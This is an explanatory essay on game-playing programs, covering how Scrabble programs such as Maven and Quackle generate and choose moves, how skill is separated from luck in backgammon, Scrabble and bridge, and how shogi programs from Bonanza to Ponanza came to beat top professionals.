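A Scrabble program can store the whole dictionary and never misspell a word, so even simple programs beat most people in the 1980s. Tournament experts were harder to beat, because they also know which tiles to keep and when to give up points. The best program probably passed them by 1998, although some lists of AI milestones give the date as 2006.

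### What the dictionary is worth

Stuart Shapiro and Howard Smith published what appears to be the first Scrabble program in 1977. In *The World's Fastest Scrabble* (1988), Appel and Jacobson compared several early programs with the one they had written in 1983.

| Program | Words | Time per move |
|---|---|---|
| Shapiro's programs | 1,600 to 2,000 | 30 to 40 seconds |
| Peter Turcan's program | 9,000 | about 2 minutes |
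| MONTY, a commercial product | 44,000 | about 2 minutes |
| Peter Weinberger's program | about 64,000 | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Appel and Jacobson's program | about 94,000 | 1 to 2 seconds |

The programs ran on different computers, so their times are only roughly comparable. Experts who reviewed MONTY beat it consistently but found it fairly challenging.

Appel and Jacobson's program found every legal move and played the one with the highest score. It had no strategy, yet it beat almost everyone. In one game Jacobson led 98–76 after two turns but lost 457–379.

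That was not enough against tournament players, who know thousands of obscure words themselves. *A Faster Scrabble Move Generation Algorithm* (Gordon, 1994) reports that a program that knows every word and always takes the highest score wins less than half its games against experts. Jacobson's game shows some of the weaknesses. The program left a Z in line with a triple-word square, and he used it to play ZEDS for 42 points. It also finished with an F and an M that it could not play, so it lost seven points and he gained seven.

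### How a program finds every move

Appel and Jacobson's program found an average of 450 legal moves a turn. Trying every word in every place would have been slow, so they stored the dictionary as a graph in which words share their beginnings and endings. CAR, CARS, CAT and CATS all start along the same path, C then A, which splits into R and T and rejoins at an optional S. Sharing paths cut the word list from about 780 kilobytes to 175, small enough to fit in a modest computer's memory.

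Every play after the first has to touch a tile already on the board, so the program started from the empty squares next to existing tiles. It worked out in advance which letters could go on each of these squares without forming an invalid word in the other direction.

Suppose the board holds only ABLE, written across, and the program has the tiles to play CARE downward through the square after the E. The R can go there because ABLER is a word. But the graph stores words from first letter to last, so the program has to choose C and A before the R. It also tries many other beginnings that it can never complete.

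Steven Gordon removed most of this waste by storing each word once for every letter in it. CARE has four entries: C/ARE, AC/RE, RAC/E and ERAC. The slash marks where the program switches from building backward to building forward. For the play above, the program uses RAC/E. It puts the R beside ABLE, adds A and C above it, then adds the E below. If no R could go next to ABLE, it would stop at once. In tests on the same computer, a program using this structure, which Gordon called a GADDAG, took 0.49 seconds a move, compared with 1.15 for the older method, but needed about five times as much memory.

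A second more or less makes a great difference for a program that plays out thousands of possible continuations before each move, but hardly any for one that just plays the highest-scoring move.

### The value of the tiles kept

Brian Sheppard began working on Scrabble in 1983 and started developing his program, Maven, in 1986. He typed in the word list from a printed dictionary. Several years later, when he compared it with someone else's list, he found eight errors in 95,000 words.

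Sheppard knew no expert players and had read none of their advice, so he worked out his own way to score a move:

evaluation = points scored + value of the tiles kept + change in the position

He usually treated the last term as zero, because an opening on the board helps both players. The exception was easy access to a triple-word square, which was usually worth less than three points.

Maven learned the value of tiles by playing against itself and adjusting its values to predict how many points a player would go on to score. The first version had about 100 values, one for each letter and the blank, and others for duplicates and for holding Q and U together. Sheppard writes that a single day of this training took the program from no knowledge to beyond the human champions of the time. He also claims that Maven disproved nearly all the experts' earlier rules. For example, experts told him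 it was very important to open or block the board at the right time, but he found that this mattered little compared with scoring points and keeping good tiles.

Maven's opening move in a 1998 game against Adam Logan, one of the best players in North America, shows the trade-off. Maven held A, C, N, T, V, Y and Z. Schaeffer (2001) gives the two plays and their scores; the tile values below are invented.

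| Play | Score | Tiles kept | Value of tiles kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZANY | 32 | C, T, V | −7 | 25 |
| CAVY | 24 | N, T, Z | +4 | 28 |

Maven played CAVY, which kept N, T and Z on its rack. This was right only if those tiles were worth at least eight points more than C, T and V, which the alternative play would have left. C and V are awkward to keep because no two-letter word in the American dictionary contains either, while the Z is worth ten points. On its next turn Maven used the Z to play DOZY for 37 points.

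### Looking a few turns ahead

The formula does not account for what the opponent might do. Ron Tiekert, a champion player, had studied positions by playing them out by hand dozens of times, and he suggested that Maven could do the same overnight. By the mid-1990s computers were fast enough for Maven to do it during a game.

Schaeffer describes the procedure for most of the game:

1. Maven generates every legal move. There are more than 700 on average, and there can be over 5,000 when it holds both blanks.
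2. It keeps the ten or so with the best total of score and tile values.
3. It plays out the next few turns after these moves, drawing random tiles for both players from those it has not seen. It typically runs about 1,000 trials of three plies.
4. It chooses the move with the best average lead in points.

This resembles a backgammon rollout, except that Maven does not play to the end of the game. Each trial lasts two to four plies, according to *Scrabble*, a University of Alberta web page. Sheppard tentatively claims that Maven was the first program to choose moves this way.

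Some experts doubted that looking ahead was useful. In the article *For him, Scrabble is a science*, Joel Sherman, a former world champion, said that looking ahead early in the game was a waste of time because there was too much randomness to come. This is a good argument against following one line deeply, but a weaker one against Maven's method, which looks only a few plies ahead and averages over many random draws.

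In the same game against Logan, Maven gave up 11 points by playing AX instead of GOX. Earlier, it held a blank with A, B, N, O, P and S. It played BOS for 26, which Sheppard considered one of the hardest moves of the game, and kept the blank with A, N and P. It then drew K, R and S and played SPANKER for 105.

### The last tiles

Maven changes its method when nine or fewer tiles remain in the bag. At this stage a player also has to think about who will draw the last tiles and who will play out first. A move that looks poor by score and tile values may be the best one, so Maven takes candidates from four lists instead of one. The lists favour:

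- a high score with good tiles kept
- a high score alone
- moves that make it hard for the opponent to play all seven tiles
- good preparation for the ending

Sheppard said that the method behind the last list "took years to tune to the point where it didn't blunder nearly always."

When one tile is left in the bag, eight tiles are unseen, and any of them could be the one in the bag. Maven can usually play out all eight cases for every legal move and count how many it wins.

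Once the bag is empty, each player can work out the other's tiles from the ones on the board, so no luck remains. Sheppard nevertheless found alpha-beta search unsuitable for these endings. They start with about 200 legal moves on average, and Maven needed about a second to generate the moves for one position, which left time to search only about 120 positions. The longest endings occur when one player is stuck with the Q. The opponent can then play one tile at a time to score as often as possible, so the ending may last 14 plies, and the highest-scoring moves are almost always bad.

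Sheppard used B*, a search method that Hans Berliner had published in 1979. B* gives each move a range instead of a single score. Suppose move A will leave Maven between 10 and 18 points better off, and move B between 5 points worse off and 12 better off. B might be the better move, so the program examines it further and finds that B can gain at most 9 points. A must be better, and the search can stop without finding A's exact value.

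Sheppard reports almost perfect play with this method in *Endgame Play in Scrabble*. The method relies on ranges that are sometimes wrong. The programmer of Macondo, a newer engine, notes in *Exhaustively solving Scrabble endgames using chess programming techniques* (Cesar's Blog, 2023) that Sheppard admitted in his doctoral thesis that B* failed in some endings. The programmer wanted a solver that was certain to find the best play, however long it took.

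### Maven and Quackle against the experts

| Date | Event | Program | Opponent | Program's wins | Program's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1986 | Tournament | Maven | Elite field | 8 | 2 |
| 1997 | Exhibition match | Maven | Adam Logan | 0 | 2 |
| March 1998 | Exhibition match | Maven | Joel Sherman and Matt Graham | 6 | 3 |
| July 1998 | Exhibition match | Maven | Adam Logan | 9 | 5 |
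| 2006 | Toronto match | Quackle | David Boys | 3 | 2 |

Maven finished second in the 1986 tournament on a tie-break. In one game it came from behind to beat Bob Felt, a future national champion, with three plays in a row worth 86 points each.

In March 1998, Sherman, the world champion, and Graham, the runner-up, played Maven as a team in a match sponsored by the *New York Times*. Schaeffer says it is unclear whether playing together helped or hindered them.

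Logan won three of the first four games in July 1998, and Maven won six of the next seven. In the twelfth game, Logan led 438–340 when Maven added its last seven tiles to an M and an O in the top left corner to make MOUTHPART. The play scored 100 points, and Maven won 440–438. Logan had put the O there himself a few turns earlier, with a play that Sheppard rated in his notes as the best available.

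Quackle is a free program whose designers included students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It gives a separate value to every combination of up to seven tiles, about three million in all, while the first Maven had about 100 values. The idea came from John O'Laughlin. Sheppard later adopted it and made the values depend on which tiles were still to come.

In 2006 Quackle played Boys, the 1995 world champion, after Boys had beaten a field of about 100 in Toronto. TIME reports that Boys won the first two games and Quackle won the last three, the final one by 482–465. The page *Quackle* on the players' results site cross-tables.com lists the program's other games. In nine games that November, it beat five of the six opponents it met who were rated above 1850, including Boys and O'Laughlin, and lost only to Logan. It also came within 19 points of losing to a player rated 1106, which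 shows how much the tiles matter.

Organisers in Toronto later invited both Maven and Quackle to a second contest. *Human vs Computer, Mark II*, an announcement from the world association of English-language Scrabble players (WESPA), says every entrant in a 26-round tournament would play a program twice. The best program would then meet the human winner in a best-of-four final.

### Which date marks superhuman play?

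Quackle's win over Boys is poor evidence that programs had passed the experts by 2006. A program as good as Boys would have won a best-of-five match half the time. Sherman estimated that he won half of his games against Quackle, but he did not say how many they had played. Quackle's career record of 18 wins and 7 losses is more impressive, but it includes games against much weaker players.

Maven's 1998 results are stronger, though the match scores alone do not settle whether it had passed the experts. It won 15 of 23 games, and a program no better than its opponents would do at least that well about one time in ten. Including Maven's two losses from 1997 raises that chance to about one in five.

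Schaeffer reports better evidence from an analysis of the July 1998 match. Maven lost an average of nine points a game through mistakes, and Logan lost 40. Most of Maven's losses came from seven missed chances to exchange tiles (69 points over the match) and from programming errors (48 points), which Sheppard then corrected. Its other mistakes lost only six points over the 14 games. In Gordon's tests, a program that always played the highest-scoring move averaged about 30 points a turn, so Logan's extra losses were worth roughly one turn a game.

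Schaeffer does not say who or what graded the moves. If Maven's own simulations did, the comparison probably favours Maven, for the same reason that rollouts may have favoured TD-Gammon. However, the grading did identify chances to exchange that Maven had missed, so it was not simply approving Maven's choices. The bias would have to be large to explain a gap of 31 points a game.

Soon after the match, Sheppard wrote that Maven belonged in the "abandon hope" class and challenged anyone who disagreed to play it. Nobody had accepted by 2001, but this is weak evidence for his claim because strong players had few reasons to accept.

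The best-supported date is therefore 1998. Maven may have been good enough earlier, since Sheppard says that a program choosing moves by score and tile values alone, without simulation, plays at championship level. But for the years between the 1986 tournament and the 1997 match, the only evidence Schaeffer gives is that Maven kept beating people in casual games. Later programs don't affect the date. In *A Novel Computer Scrabble Engine Based on Probability* (2021), González Romero claims only championship-level play for his engine, a level Maven had reached more than 20 years before.

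## How can skill be told from luck in backgammon, Scrabble and bridge?

Berliner, writing about BKG's win over Luigi Villa, noted that skill is much harder to measure in games that involve luck than in games of pure skill. Averaging results over many games helps, but it can take thousands of games to show which of two strong players is better, so players have looked for ways to get more evidence out of each game.

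### How little one short match proves

Berliner estimated that a good intermediate player had a one in three chance of winning a 7-point match against Villa, while Villa's equal would win half the time. BKG's win was therefore only one and a half times as likely if it was Villa's equal as if it was a good intermediate player. A spectator who had given the program a 10 per cent chance of being Villa's equal and a 90 per cent chance of being a good intermediate player should have raised the 10 per cent to about 14 per cent after the match. The 7–1 score makes the win look more decisive than it was, because three of BKG's seven points came from doubling.

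A longer match helps less than one might expect. Many backgammon sites rate players with a formula that an early internet server, FIBS, made popular. Backgammon Galore, a website of articles on the game, tabulates its predictions. The weaker player's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(D√N / 2000))

where D is the gap between the two ratings and N is the length of the match in points. A player rated 500 points below the opponent has a 36 per cent chance in a 1-point match and 18 per cent in a 7-point match. Berliner's one in three corresponds to a gap of about 230 points. He expected the intermediate player to do considerably worse over 25 points, but the formula still gives that player about one chance in five.

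Only very large gaps in skill show up quickly. Free Range Statistics' *Skill v luck in determining backgammon winners* (2016) gives a master about a 75 per cent chance of beating a beginner in a 1-point match and a nearly 100 per cent chance in matches to 11 points or more.

### How many games it takes

The standard deviation measures how far single results typically fall from the average. For a backgammon game with doubling it is about 3 points, a rule of thumb that agrees with one player's records of several hundred games. An average over n games varies less, and its standard error, which is its typical distance from the true average, is about 3/√n points. As a rough test, a lead of two standard errors is too large to put down to luck.

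| Games | Standard error, points a game | Lead needed, points a game |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 2,000 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

In 1998, TD-Gammon lost to Malcolm Davis by 0.08 points a game over 100 games. Given the luck involved in 100 games, the program could have been anywhere from about 0.7 points a game worse than Davis to 0.5 better. The analysis of their moves put the program 0.133 points a game ahead, which the match score can neither confirm nor contradict.

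It would take about 2,000 games to show a gap of 0.133 from the score alone, since 2 × 3/√n = 0.133 gives n ≈ 2,035. Even then, the program would fall short of the required lead about half the time. An 80 per cent chance of reaching it would take about 4,000 games, or some 670 hours at ten minutes a game.

Real scores also vary more than this arithmetic assumes. The 32-point gammon that TD-Gammon lost in that match lowered its average by 0.32 points a game, more than one standard error.

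Programs can play each other much faster, but the best ones are very close in strength. Backgammon Galore's *Which Backgammon Program Is Strongest?* describes Michael Depreli's tests but gives no final score for his 500-game series. Tom Keith, who runs the site, comments that 500 games are too few for a meaningful result, even after correcting for luck.

### Grading every decision

Tesauro compared three ways of measuring a backgammon program's skill. The program can play thousands of games against another program, but the result is hard to translate into human terms. It can usually play only a few dozen games against masters. The third method uses rollouts, which play out each choice many times, to add up the equity (expected points) a player gave away at each decision. Each player makes about 25 moves a game, so this method yields many more observations than the final score does, and later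 dice rolls do not affect them.

A rollout is a sample, so its result also depends on luck. In an example from the GNU Backgammon manual, 100 trials end in 53 single wins, 31 single losses, nine gammon wins, six gammon losses and one backgammon win. These average +0.31 points with a standard error of about 0.12. The manual gives 0.26 and 0.06, which do not match its counts. GNU Backgammon reduces the luck by controlling the first rolls, so that in a rollout of 1,296 trials every combination of the first two rolls comes up exactly once.

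The most widely used summary of a player's mistakes is the Performance Rating, or PR:

PR = 500 × equity lost ÷ number of decisions

A player who gives up 2 points over 200 decisions loses 0.01 points per decision and has a PR of 5. Lower is better.

eXtreme Gammon, the program that introduced the rating, counts only decisions that are not obvious. It leaves out forced moves, plays where the best and worst choices differ by less than 0.001 points, and chances to double where doubling would be a mistake of more than 0.2 points. Snowie's older error rate divided the equity lost by all the turns both players took. eXtreme Gammon's makers objected that a player could improve this rate by playing on for ten turns in a hopeless position instead of resigning.

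The programs label these numbers. The second column below converts GNU Backgammon's bands to the PR scale, although the two programs count decisions slightly differently.

| Label | eXtreme Gammon | GNU Backgammon |
|---|---|---|
| World champion / supernatural | 0–2.5 | 0–1 |
| World class | 2.5–5 | 1–2.5 |
| Expert | 5–7.5 | 2.5–4 |
| Advanced | 7.5–12.5 | 4–6 |
| Intermediate | 12.5–17.5 | 6–9 |
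| Casual player | 17.5–22.5 | 9–13 |
| Beginner | 22.5–30 | 13–17.5 |

One program labels a player with a PR of 7 an expert and the other labels the same player intermediate, so the number is more useful than the label. Assuming 25 moves a game, Davis's errors in 1998 work out to a PR of about 3.7 and TD-Gammon's to about 1. Leaving out forced moves would raise both figures somewhat.

Since 2014 the Backgammon Masters Awarding Body (BMAB) has given players titles based on their PR in live tournament matches, but a single match is a small sample. Madsen (2025), in *Confidence intervals for PR*, found that the equity he lost per decision in his online matches had a standard deviation of 0.038 points, or 19 on the PR scale. A 17-point match gives each player about 230 decisions, so his PR for one match would usually fall within 2.5 of his true level. He averages about 5.3, so his PR could be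 close to a world champion's in one match and only that of an advanced player in the next.

Real changes in skill are easier to detect over more decisions. Madsen scored 4.4 in one qualifying tournament and 6.4 in another a year later, with more than 1,200 decisions in each. He calculates that the chance of a gap that large would have been about 1 in 100 if his skill had stayed the same, though he notes that he may have faced harder positions the second time.

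Error rates are a limited measure of skill because they depend partly on how difficult the positions are. Backgammon Galore's *Normalizing Errors* reports that when both players need one point to win the match, many players who usually rate as advanced achieve world-class error rates.

Even so, grading decisions takes far fewer games than counting points. With Madsen's standard deviation for both players and 25 decisions a game, the 0.133-point gap between TD-Gammon and Davis could be told from luck after about 16 games instead of 2,000, provided the grades are right.

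### Subtracting the luck

Another method starts from the result of the game and removes the effect of the dice. Zare (2000), a mathematician, based it on this equation:

final result − starting value = net luck + net skill

An even game starts at zero, so net skill is the result minus net luck. A program estimates the luck in three steps.

1. Before each roll, it values the best play for every possible roll and averages these values, weighting each roll by its probability.
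2. After the roll, it subtracts that average from the value of the best play for the roll that came up. The difference is the luck of the roll.
3. At the end, it adds up one player's luck, subtracts the other's, and takes the total away from the result.

The luck of a roll should be measured from the average value of the positions that all the possible rolls lead to. In Zare's example, a program values a position at +0.2 before the roll, but half the rolls lead to positions it values at +1 and half to positions it values at −1. Measured from +0.2, a good roll would count as +0.8 of luck and a bad one as −1.2, so the dice would seem unlucky on average. Measured from the average of zero, the luck is +1 or −1, which cancels out on average over fair dice. This is true even if the program judges positions badly, so its mistakes make the answer less precise but do not favour either player.

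Zare tried this on a 1-point match that JellyFish won against Snowie. He counted the win as +1 and put JellyFish's net luck at +0.865, more than half of it from one double 6 near the end. Subtracting the luck left +0.135 for skill, so JellyFish seemed to have played better. Snowie's grades for the same moves favoured Snowie, putting JellyFish's errors at 0.98 per cent of the match and Snowie's at 0.17 per cent. Zare thought the grades were probably closer to the truth here, since his figure still contained some luck. Over many matches that remaining luck averages out, but a bias in the grades does not.

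He guessed that the adjustment cuts the noise to between a fifth and a tenth. The number of games needed is proportional to the square of the noise, so between 20 and 80 games would be needed instead of 2,000.

The same correction made rollouts more reliable. According to Backgammon Galore, programs then needed fewer trials, so they could use their slower, stronger settings for rollouts.

### Can a program judge its own kind?

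The grades given to TD-Gammon and Maven may be biased, because the judge may share the program's mistakes. The GNU Backgammon manual gives an extreme example. If GNU Backgammon does not look ahead when it grades a match between two versions of itself, it favours the version that also does not look ahead, although the version that does is clearly stronger.

Rollouts reduce this problem because the program plays the position out instead of relying on its initial evaluation. Tesauro reports that experts trusted rollouts by Expert Backgammon, a commercial program that did not play at expert level, for most ordinary positions but trusted them less for doubling decisions.

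A later test measured how much the results depend on the program used to judge the plays. In 2010 Depreli repeated his 2005 comparison on another 500 games, and volunteers rolled out the 4,903 disputed decisions with GNU Backgammon. Two years later, another group repeated the rollouts with a stronger program, eXtreme Gammon 2. Backgammon Galore reports that the total errors of five settings of the first eXtreme Gammon fell by 12 to 19 per cent, but the settings stayed in the same order. According to the new rollouts, the choices that the old ones favoured lost 6.3 points in all, or about 0.013 points a game, a tenth of the measured gap between TD-Gammon and Davis.

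This is encouraging, but the new judge came from the same family as the program whose errors fell most clearly. The test also used positions from games between programs, and people may reach more of the long backgames that programs handle poorly. Luck adjustment answers the objection better because it does not depend on the judge being right. A luck-adjusted score for the 1998 match would be a useful check on the grades given to its moves.

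### Scrabble

Tournament Scrabble players have ratings that work much like chess ratings. Players gain points when they win more games than their ratings predict and lose points when they win fewer. These ratings take many games to become reliable. On the chess scale, a rating based on 25 games, the number recorded for Quackle, is uncertain by nearly 150 points either way, even if all the opponents are of similar strength.

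Scores give more information than wins. *Variance Decomposition and Replication In Scrabble* (Thomas, 2011) reports 4.94 million games between two copies of a fast Quackle player that does not look ahead. The difference between their scores had a standard deviation of about 100 points. The player who went first led by 14 points on average, and an early blank was worth about 30 points.

These figures help in judging Maven's 1998 match against Adam Logan. The analysis showed that Logan's mistakes lost him 31 more points a game than Maven's did, which is about the value of one extra blank. A player with a 31-point advantage should win about 62 per cent of games, and Maven won nine of 14, or 64 per cent. This agreement is weak support for the analysis, because the average difference in score over 14 games has a standard error of 27 points. Showing a 31-point advantage would take about 40 games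 using the scores, and nearly 70 using only wins and losses.

Thomas also found a way to remove some of the luck by fixing the order of the tiles. One player drew from the front and the other from the back, so different pairs could play with almost the same tiles. He played 100 games with each of 49,400 orders and found that the order accounted for half the variance in the score difference. If organisers could remove that half, the standard deviation would fall to about 71 points and they would need half as many games. The other half remains because each game produces a different board.

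Judging individual moves by simulation is harder in Scrabble than in backgammon because the opponent's tiles are hidden. Drawing them at random is a poor guess when the opponent has just played two tiles and has probably kept five good ones. Most simulations also stop after a few turns, so the result depends partly on the program's own values for the tiles left on the rack, which may be the same values that led it to choose the move. Average points can also be the wrong goal near the end, when a player who is far behind should accept a lower average for a better chance of winning. Maven's advantage over Logan is therefore less certain than TD-Gammon's over Davis.

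### Duplicate bridge

Bridge players reduced the luck of the cards long before computers played the game. In duplicate bridge, different people play the same deal. In a team match, one pair holds the North and South cards at one table, and their teammates hold the East and West cards at another, so each team has the stronger cards once.

In a typical deal, Team A's North–South pair bids four spades and makes it, scoring 420 points. At the other table, Team B's pair bids the same contract with the same cards but falls one trick short, which gives Team A another 50 points, for a total of 470.

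Players then convert the difference into international match points, or IMPs, on a fixed scale. A difference of 20 points earns 1 IMP, 470 earns 10, and 4,000 or more earns the maximum of 24. Larger differences earn proportionally fewer IMPs, so a single deal with an extreme result is less likely to decide the match. In 2022, the French company NukkAI also used identical deals to compare its program with eight champions.

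Duplicate scoring leaves some luck in the result, because the right play can still fail. Suppose one declarer chooses a line that works for 70 per cent of the ways the hidden cards could lie, and the other chooses a line that works for the remaining 30 per cent. With 10 IMPs at stake, the better player gains 4 IMPs a deal on average, with a standard deviation of about 9. It takes about 20 such deals for the expected lead to reach two standard errors. Many deals offer no choice like this, so a match needs many more than 20 deals to show which side is better.

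## Why did shogi programs need four decades to beat title holders?

The first shogi program dates from late 1974, but no program beat the Meijin, who holds one of the game's two most prestigious titles, until 2017. By then programs had played chess better than the best people for about a decade, and Othello for two. Shogi took longer mainly because captured pieces can come back into play, which makes it hard for a program to search far ahead and even harder for it to judge a position.

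### What captured pieces do to the game

All 40 shogi pieces stay in use to the end of the game because players can drop captured pieces back onto the board. If each player holds a captured gold general and silver general, 36 pieces remain on the board and 45 squares are empty. The player to move can drop either piece on any of those squares, which adds 90 moves to the ordinary ones. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) estimates 80 to 120 choices a turn. With 92 choices, an eight-ply alpha-beta search that always tries the best move first evaluates about 140 million positions. With 35, a common figure for chess, it evaluates about 3 million.

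Shogi programs cannot use endgame databases, which helped Chinook so much in checkers. Chinook's team built its databases up from endings with few pieces, but shogi has no such endings because captured pieces stay in the game, in the captor's hand. Programs instead search specifically for forced checkmates. They became much better than people at this, but it helps only once a mate is near.

The drops also make it hard to score a position. Hoki and Kaneko (2014), in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search*, point out that the balance of pieces matters less than in chess, especially near the end. A player can give up a rook for a gold and win if the gold is the piece needed to checkmate the king. A program also cannot judge a king's safety from its defenders alone, because the same three defenders may be enough when the opponent has only pawns in hand and useless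 when he has two golds to drop beside the king.

Exact placement also matters more in shogi than in chess. Igami (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation*, notes that four of the eight kinds of shogi piece move only one square at a time, compared with two of six in chess. A misplaced gold may never get back into position, whereas a chess queen can return from the wrong side of the board in a move or two.

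### From beginners to strong amateurs

Amateur shogi players rise through kyu and then dan grades. Professionals have a separate dan scale that starts at 4 dan, so a professional 4 dan is far stronger than an amateur 4 dan.

Programs of the 1980s played at kyu level. They took a long time to move, and their moves often had no apparent purpose. Hitoshi Matsubara, a computer scientist who worked on shogi for decades, puts programs at amateur dan level in the 1990s, strong amateur level in the 2000s and professional level in the 2010s. He gives these dates in *コンピュータ将棋プロジェクトの終了宣言* (2015), his announcement that a national computer shogi project was over. These are one expert's estimates by decade, but results from the time agree with them.

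The first computer shogi championship took place on 2 December 1990 with six programs. According to Takenobu Takizawa's *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)(6)* (2020), even the leading entrants were weak in the early years, but they improved quickly from about 2005. In quick exhibition games of 25 minutes a side, a professional 5 dan named Katsumata lost to the program IS Shogi in 2003 after starting without his rook and bishop. He lost again in 2004, when he gave up only his rook, and in 2005, when he gave up only his bishop. In October 2005 Toshiyuki Moriuchi, then the Meijin, started without his bishop and beat the program YSS.

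Programs overtook the best amateurs in 2008. Yukio Kato, who held a national amateur title, had beaten Bonanza in 2006 and YSS in 2007, but he lost to Tanase Shogi in May 2008. That month Gekisashi beat another amateur champion, Toru Shimizugami, in a 15-minute game, and in November it beat him again in a game with an hour for each player.

### How Bonanza learned from professionals

Kunihito Hoki, a chemist at the University of Toronto, wrote Bonanza in his spare time in 2005, and it won the world computer championship the next year. He had changed both the search and the evaluation.

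Early chess programs imitated people by using built-in knowledge to pick a few promising moves and looking only at those. In *プロ棋士対コンピュータ将棋*, an article about programs playing professionals, Matsubara explains that this knowledge was too poor and the programs often left out the right move. Even a program that keeps the right move 95 per cent of the time has only a 77 per cent chance of keeping it five turns in a row. Shogi programmers had been tempted to select moves in the same way because the game has so many legal moves. Bonanza instead used a full-width search, which considers every legal move and relies on alpha-beta search to save work.

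Its evaluation function was a weighted sum, as in chess. Besides the usual piece values, it had a weight for each arrangement of three pieces that included one or both kings, so it could score an attacking gold differently depending on where the king and a particular defender stood. One king and two other pieces can be placed on the board in 81 × 80 × 79 = 511,920 ways, and there are many possible pairs of pieces, so the number of weights reached tens of millions. Igami puts it at 50 million for the mature version. IBM's engineers had adjusted Deep Blue's 8,150 weights by hand, which was clearly impractical with this many.

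Hoki fitted the weights to the moves of professional players. Michael Buro had fitted Logistello's Othello patterns to the final scores of games, but Hoki and Kaneko knew of no chess-like game in which fitting to wins and losses had produced a decent evaluation. The data for the large version was about five million moves from some 50,000 official professional games. There were ten times as many weights as moves, so Hoki had to restrict how freely the weights could vary. He also tried adding 50,000 amateur games played online, to cover rare positions in which a king escapes into enemy territory, but dropped them because they made Bonanza weaker.

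### What the method minimises

The simplest way to measure disagreement with the professionals is to count, in each position, the legal moves that the program scores at least as high as the professional's move, and add up the counts. Arthur Samuel had used nearly the same count in 1967 to test his checkers tables. The count is difficult to minimise directly because it stays the same while a weight changes slightly and then suddenly jumps by one.

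Hoki and Kaneko therefore replaced the count with a smooth function:

J = Σ T(s(professional's move) − s(other move)), summed over all positions and all other legal moves

T(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(ax))

- s(move) is the score that a search gives after the move, not the score of the position immediately after it.
- T is close to 1 when the other move scores much higher and close to 0 when it scores much lower.
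- a is a positive constant that sets how sharply T changes between the two.

In an invented example, a position has four legal moves. The professional's move scores 100 and the others score 150, 90 and −300. Only one move scores higher, so the count is 1. With a = 0.02, the three values of T are 0.73, 0.45 and almost 0, so the position adds 1.18 to J. If a change of weights raises the professional's move to 130, the position adds only 0.91, so J reflects the improvement even though the count is still 1.

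The full objective has two more terms. The first constrains the weights to a sensible range, because otherwise setting every weight to zero would be a trivial solution and the program would learn nothing. The second discourages large weights, so that the program does not fit the quirks of a limited set of games.

The fitting repeats three steps:

1. The program runs a shallow search after every legal move in every training position and records the position that each search ends at.
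2. It estimates how J would change if each weight rose slightly.
3. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers J, then starts again.

The steps have to be small because changing the weights also changes the positions where the searches end, so large steps would be based on outdated information.

Hoki's first paper on the method, *Optimal control of minimax search results to learn positional evaluation* (2006), used about 60,000 games and a little over 10,000 weights. He believed it was the first automatic method of this kind that was useful in practice for chess or its relatives. Gerald Tesauro had published a related method, comparison training, in 2001, but had used it to adjust fewer than 200 weights. By 2014 Hoki and Kaneko could adjust more than 40 million.

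A program trained to agree with professionals could still surpass them. Its training searches were shallow, so its evaluation learned to pick out good moves with little lookahead. In a real game, the program combined that evaluation with a much deeper search.

### What followed when Hoki published the code

Hoki released Bonanza's source code, and in 2009 the world championship added it to a library of code that entrants could use. Takenobu Takizawa counted 5 programs built on it among the 37 entrants in 2011, and 10 among about 40 in each year from 2013 to 2015. He regrets that programmers lost some of the fun of building everything themselves, but has no doubt that sharing code made programs improve faster.

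Programmers who did not use Bonanza's code often used Hoki's method. In *Learning of Evaluation Functions by Game Records in Shogi* (2010), Kaneko and Yamaguchi fitted more than a million features in a similar way and built a strong program from them. According to *Comparison Training for Computer Chinese Chess* (2018), most top shogi programs adopted Hoki's approach. Issei Yamamoto named his program Ponanza after Bonanza and called it a lesser copy.

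In 2014, Yamamoto went beyond the professionals' games and began having Ponanza play against itself to find better weights. On Floodgate, an internet server where shogi programs play and are rated, the highest rating rose by only 59 points between May 2011 and May 2013. It rose by 374 points in the year to May 2015, when a version of Ponanza held first place. Self-play probably contributed to the jump, though the ratings alone don't show how much came from other improvements.

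### The games against professionals

The Japan Shogi Association had restricted public games between professionals and programs since October 2005, so few were played. Takenobu Takizawa lists the main ones, all played without a handicap.

| Date | Program | Opponent | Hours each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2007 | Bonanza | Akira Watanabe, Ryuo champion | 2 | Watanabe won |
| 11 October 2010 | Akara 2010 | Ichiyo Shimizu, women's title holder | 3 | Akara won |
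| 14 January 2012 | Bonkras | Kunio Yonenaga, retired Meijin | 3 | Bonkras won |
| March–April 2013 | Five programs | Five professionals | 4 | Programs won 3–1, with one draw |
| March–April 2014 | Five programs | Five professionals | 5 | Programs won 4–1 |
| March–April 2015 | Five programs | Five professionals | 5 | Professionals won 3–2 |
| April–May 2016 | Ponanza | Takayuki Yamasaki | 8 | Ponanza won 2–0 |
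| April–May 2017 | Ponanza | Amahiko Sato, Meijin | 5 | Ponanza won 2–0 |

The Akara row follows Matsubara, who led the program's side.

Running on a single eight-core computer, Bonanza played Watanabe, whose Ryuo title ranks with the Meijin title, and resigned after 112 moves. Watanabe thought he could have lost if Bonanza had strengthened its defence before attacking, and he later regretted agreeing to play. Bonanza was still well short of his level. Two months later it lost to YSS, which then lost to Kato, an amateur.

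Akara consisted of four programs (Gekisashi, GPS Shogi, Bonanza and YSS) that ran on 169 computers and voted on each move. Shimizu resigned after 86 moves. Watanabe said Shimizu had had plenty of chances to win. The game was an official first, but women professionals play in a separate system, so the result is weak evidence of how Akara would have done against Watanabe.

Bonkras, a program in the Bonanza family, ran on six servers and searched 18 million positions a second. Yonenaga, who was 68 and had last been Meijin in the 1990s, prepared with a copy of the program. Hoki had told him that Bonanza-type programs behaved oddly if White opened by moving his king. Yonenaga played that move and seemed to hold the program back for much of the game, but lost in 113 moves. Immediately afterwards Yonenaga, who was president of the shogi association, announced that five professionals would play five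 programs, which became the Denou-sen series of team matches.

In the 2013 match, Tsutsukana used one processor, while GPS Shogi used 667 and searched 280 million positions a second. GPS Shogi beat Hiroyuki Miura, an 8 dan who then ranked about 15th. In 2014 the organisers limited every program to a single six-core processor. The programs still won four games of five, although three of them searched only 3 to 4 million positions a second, so their advantage that year did not depend on huge computers.

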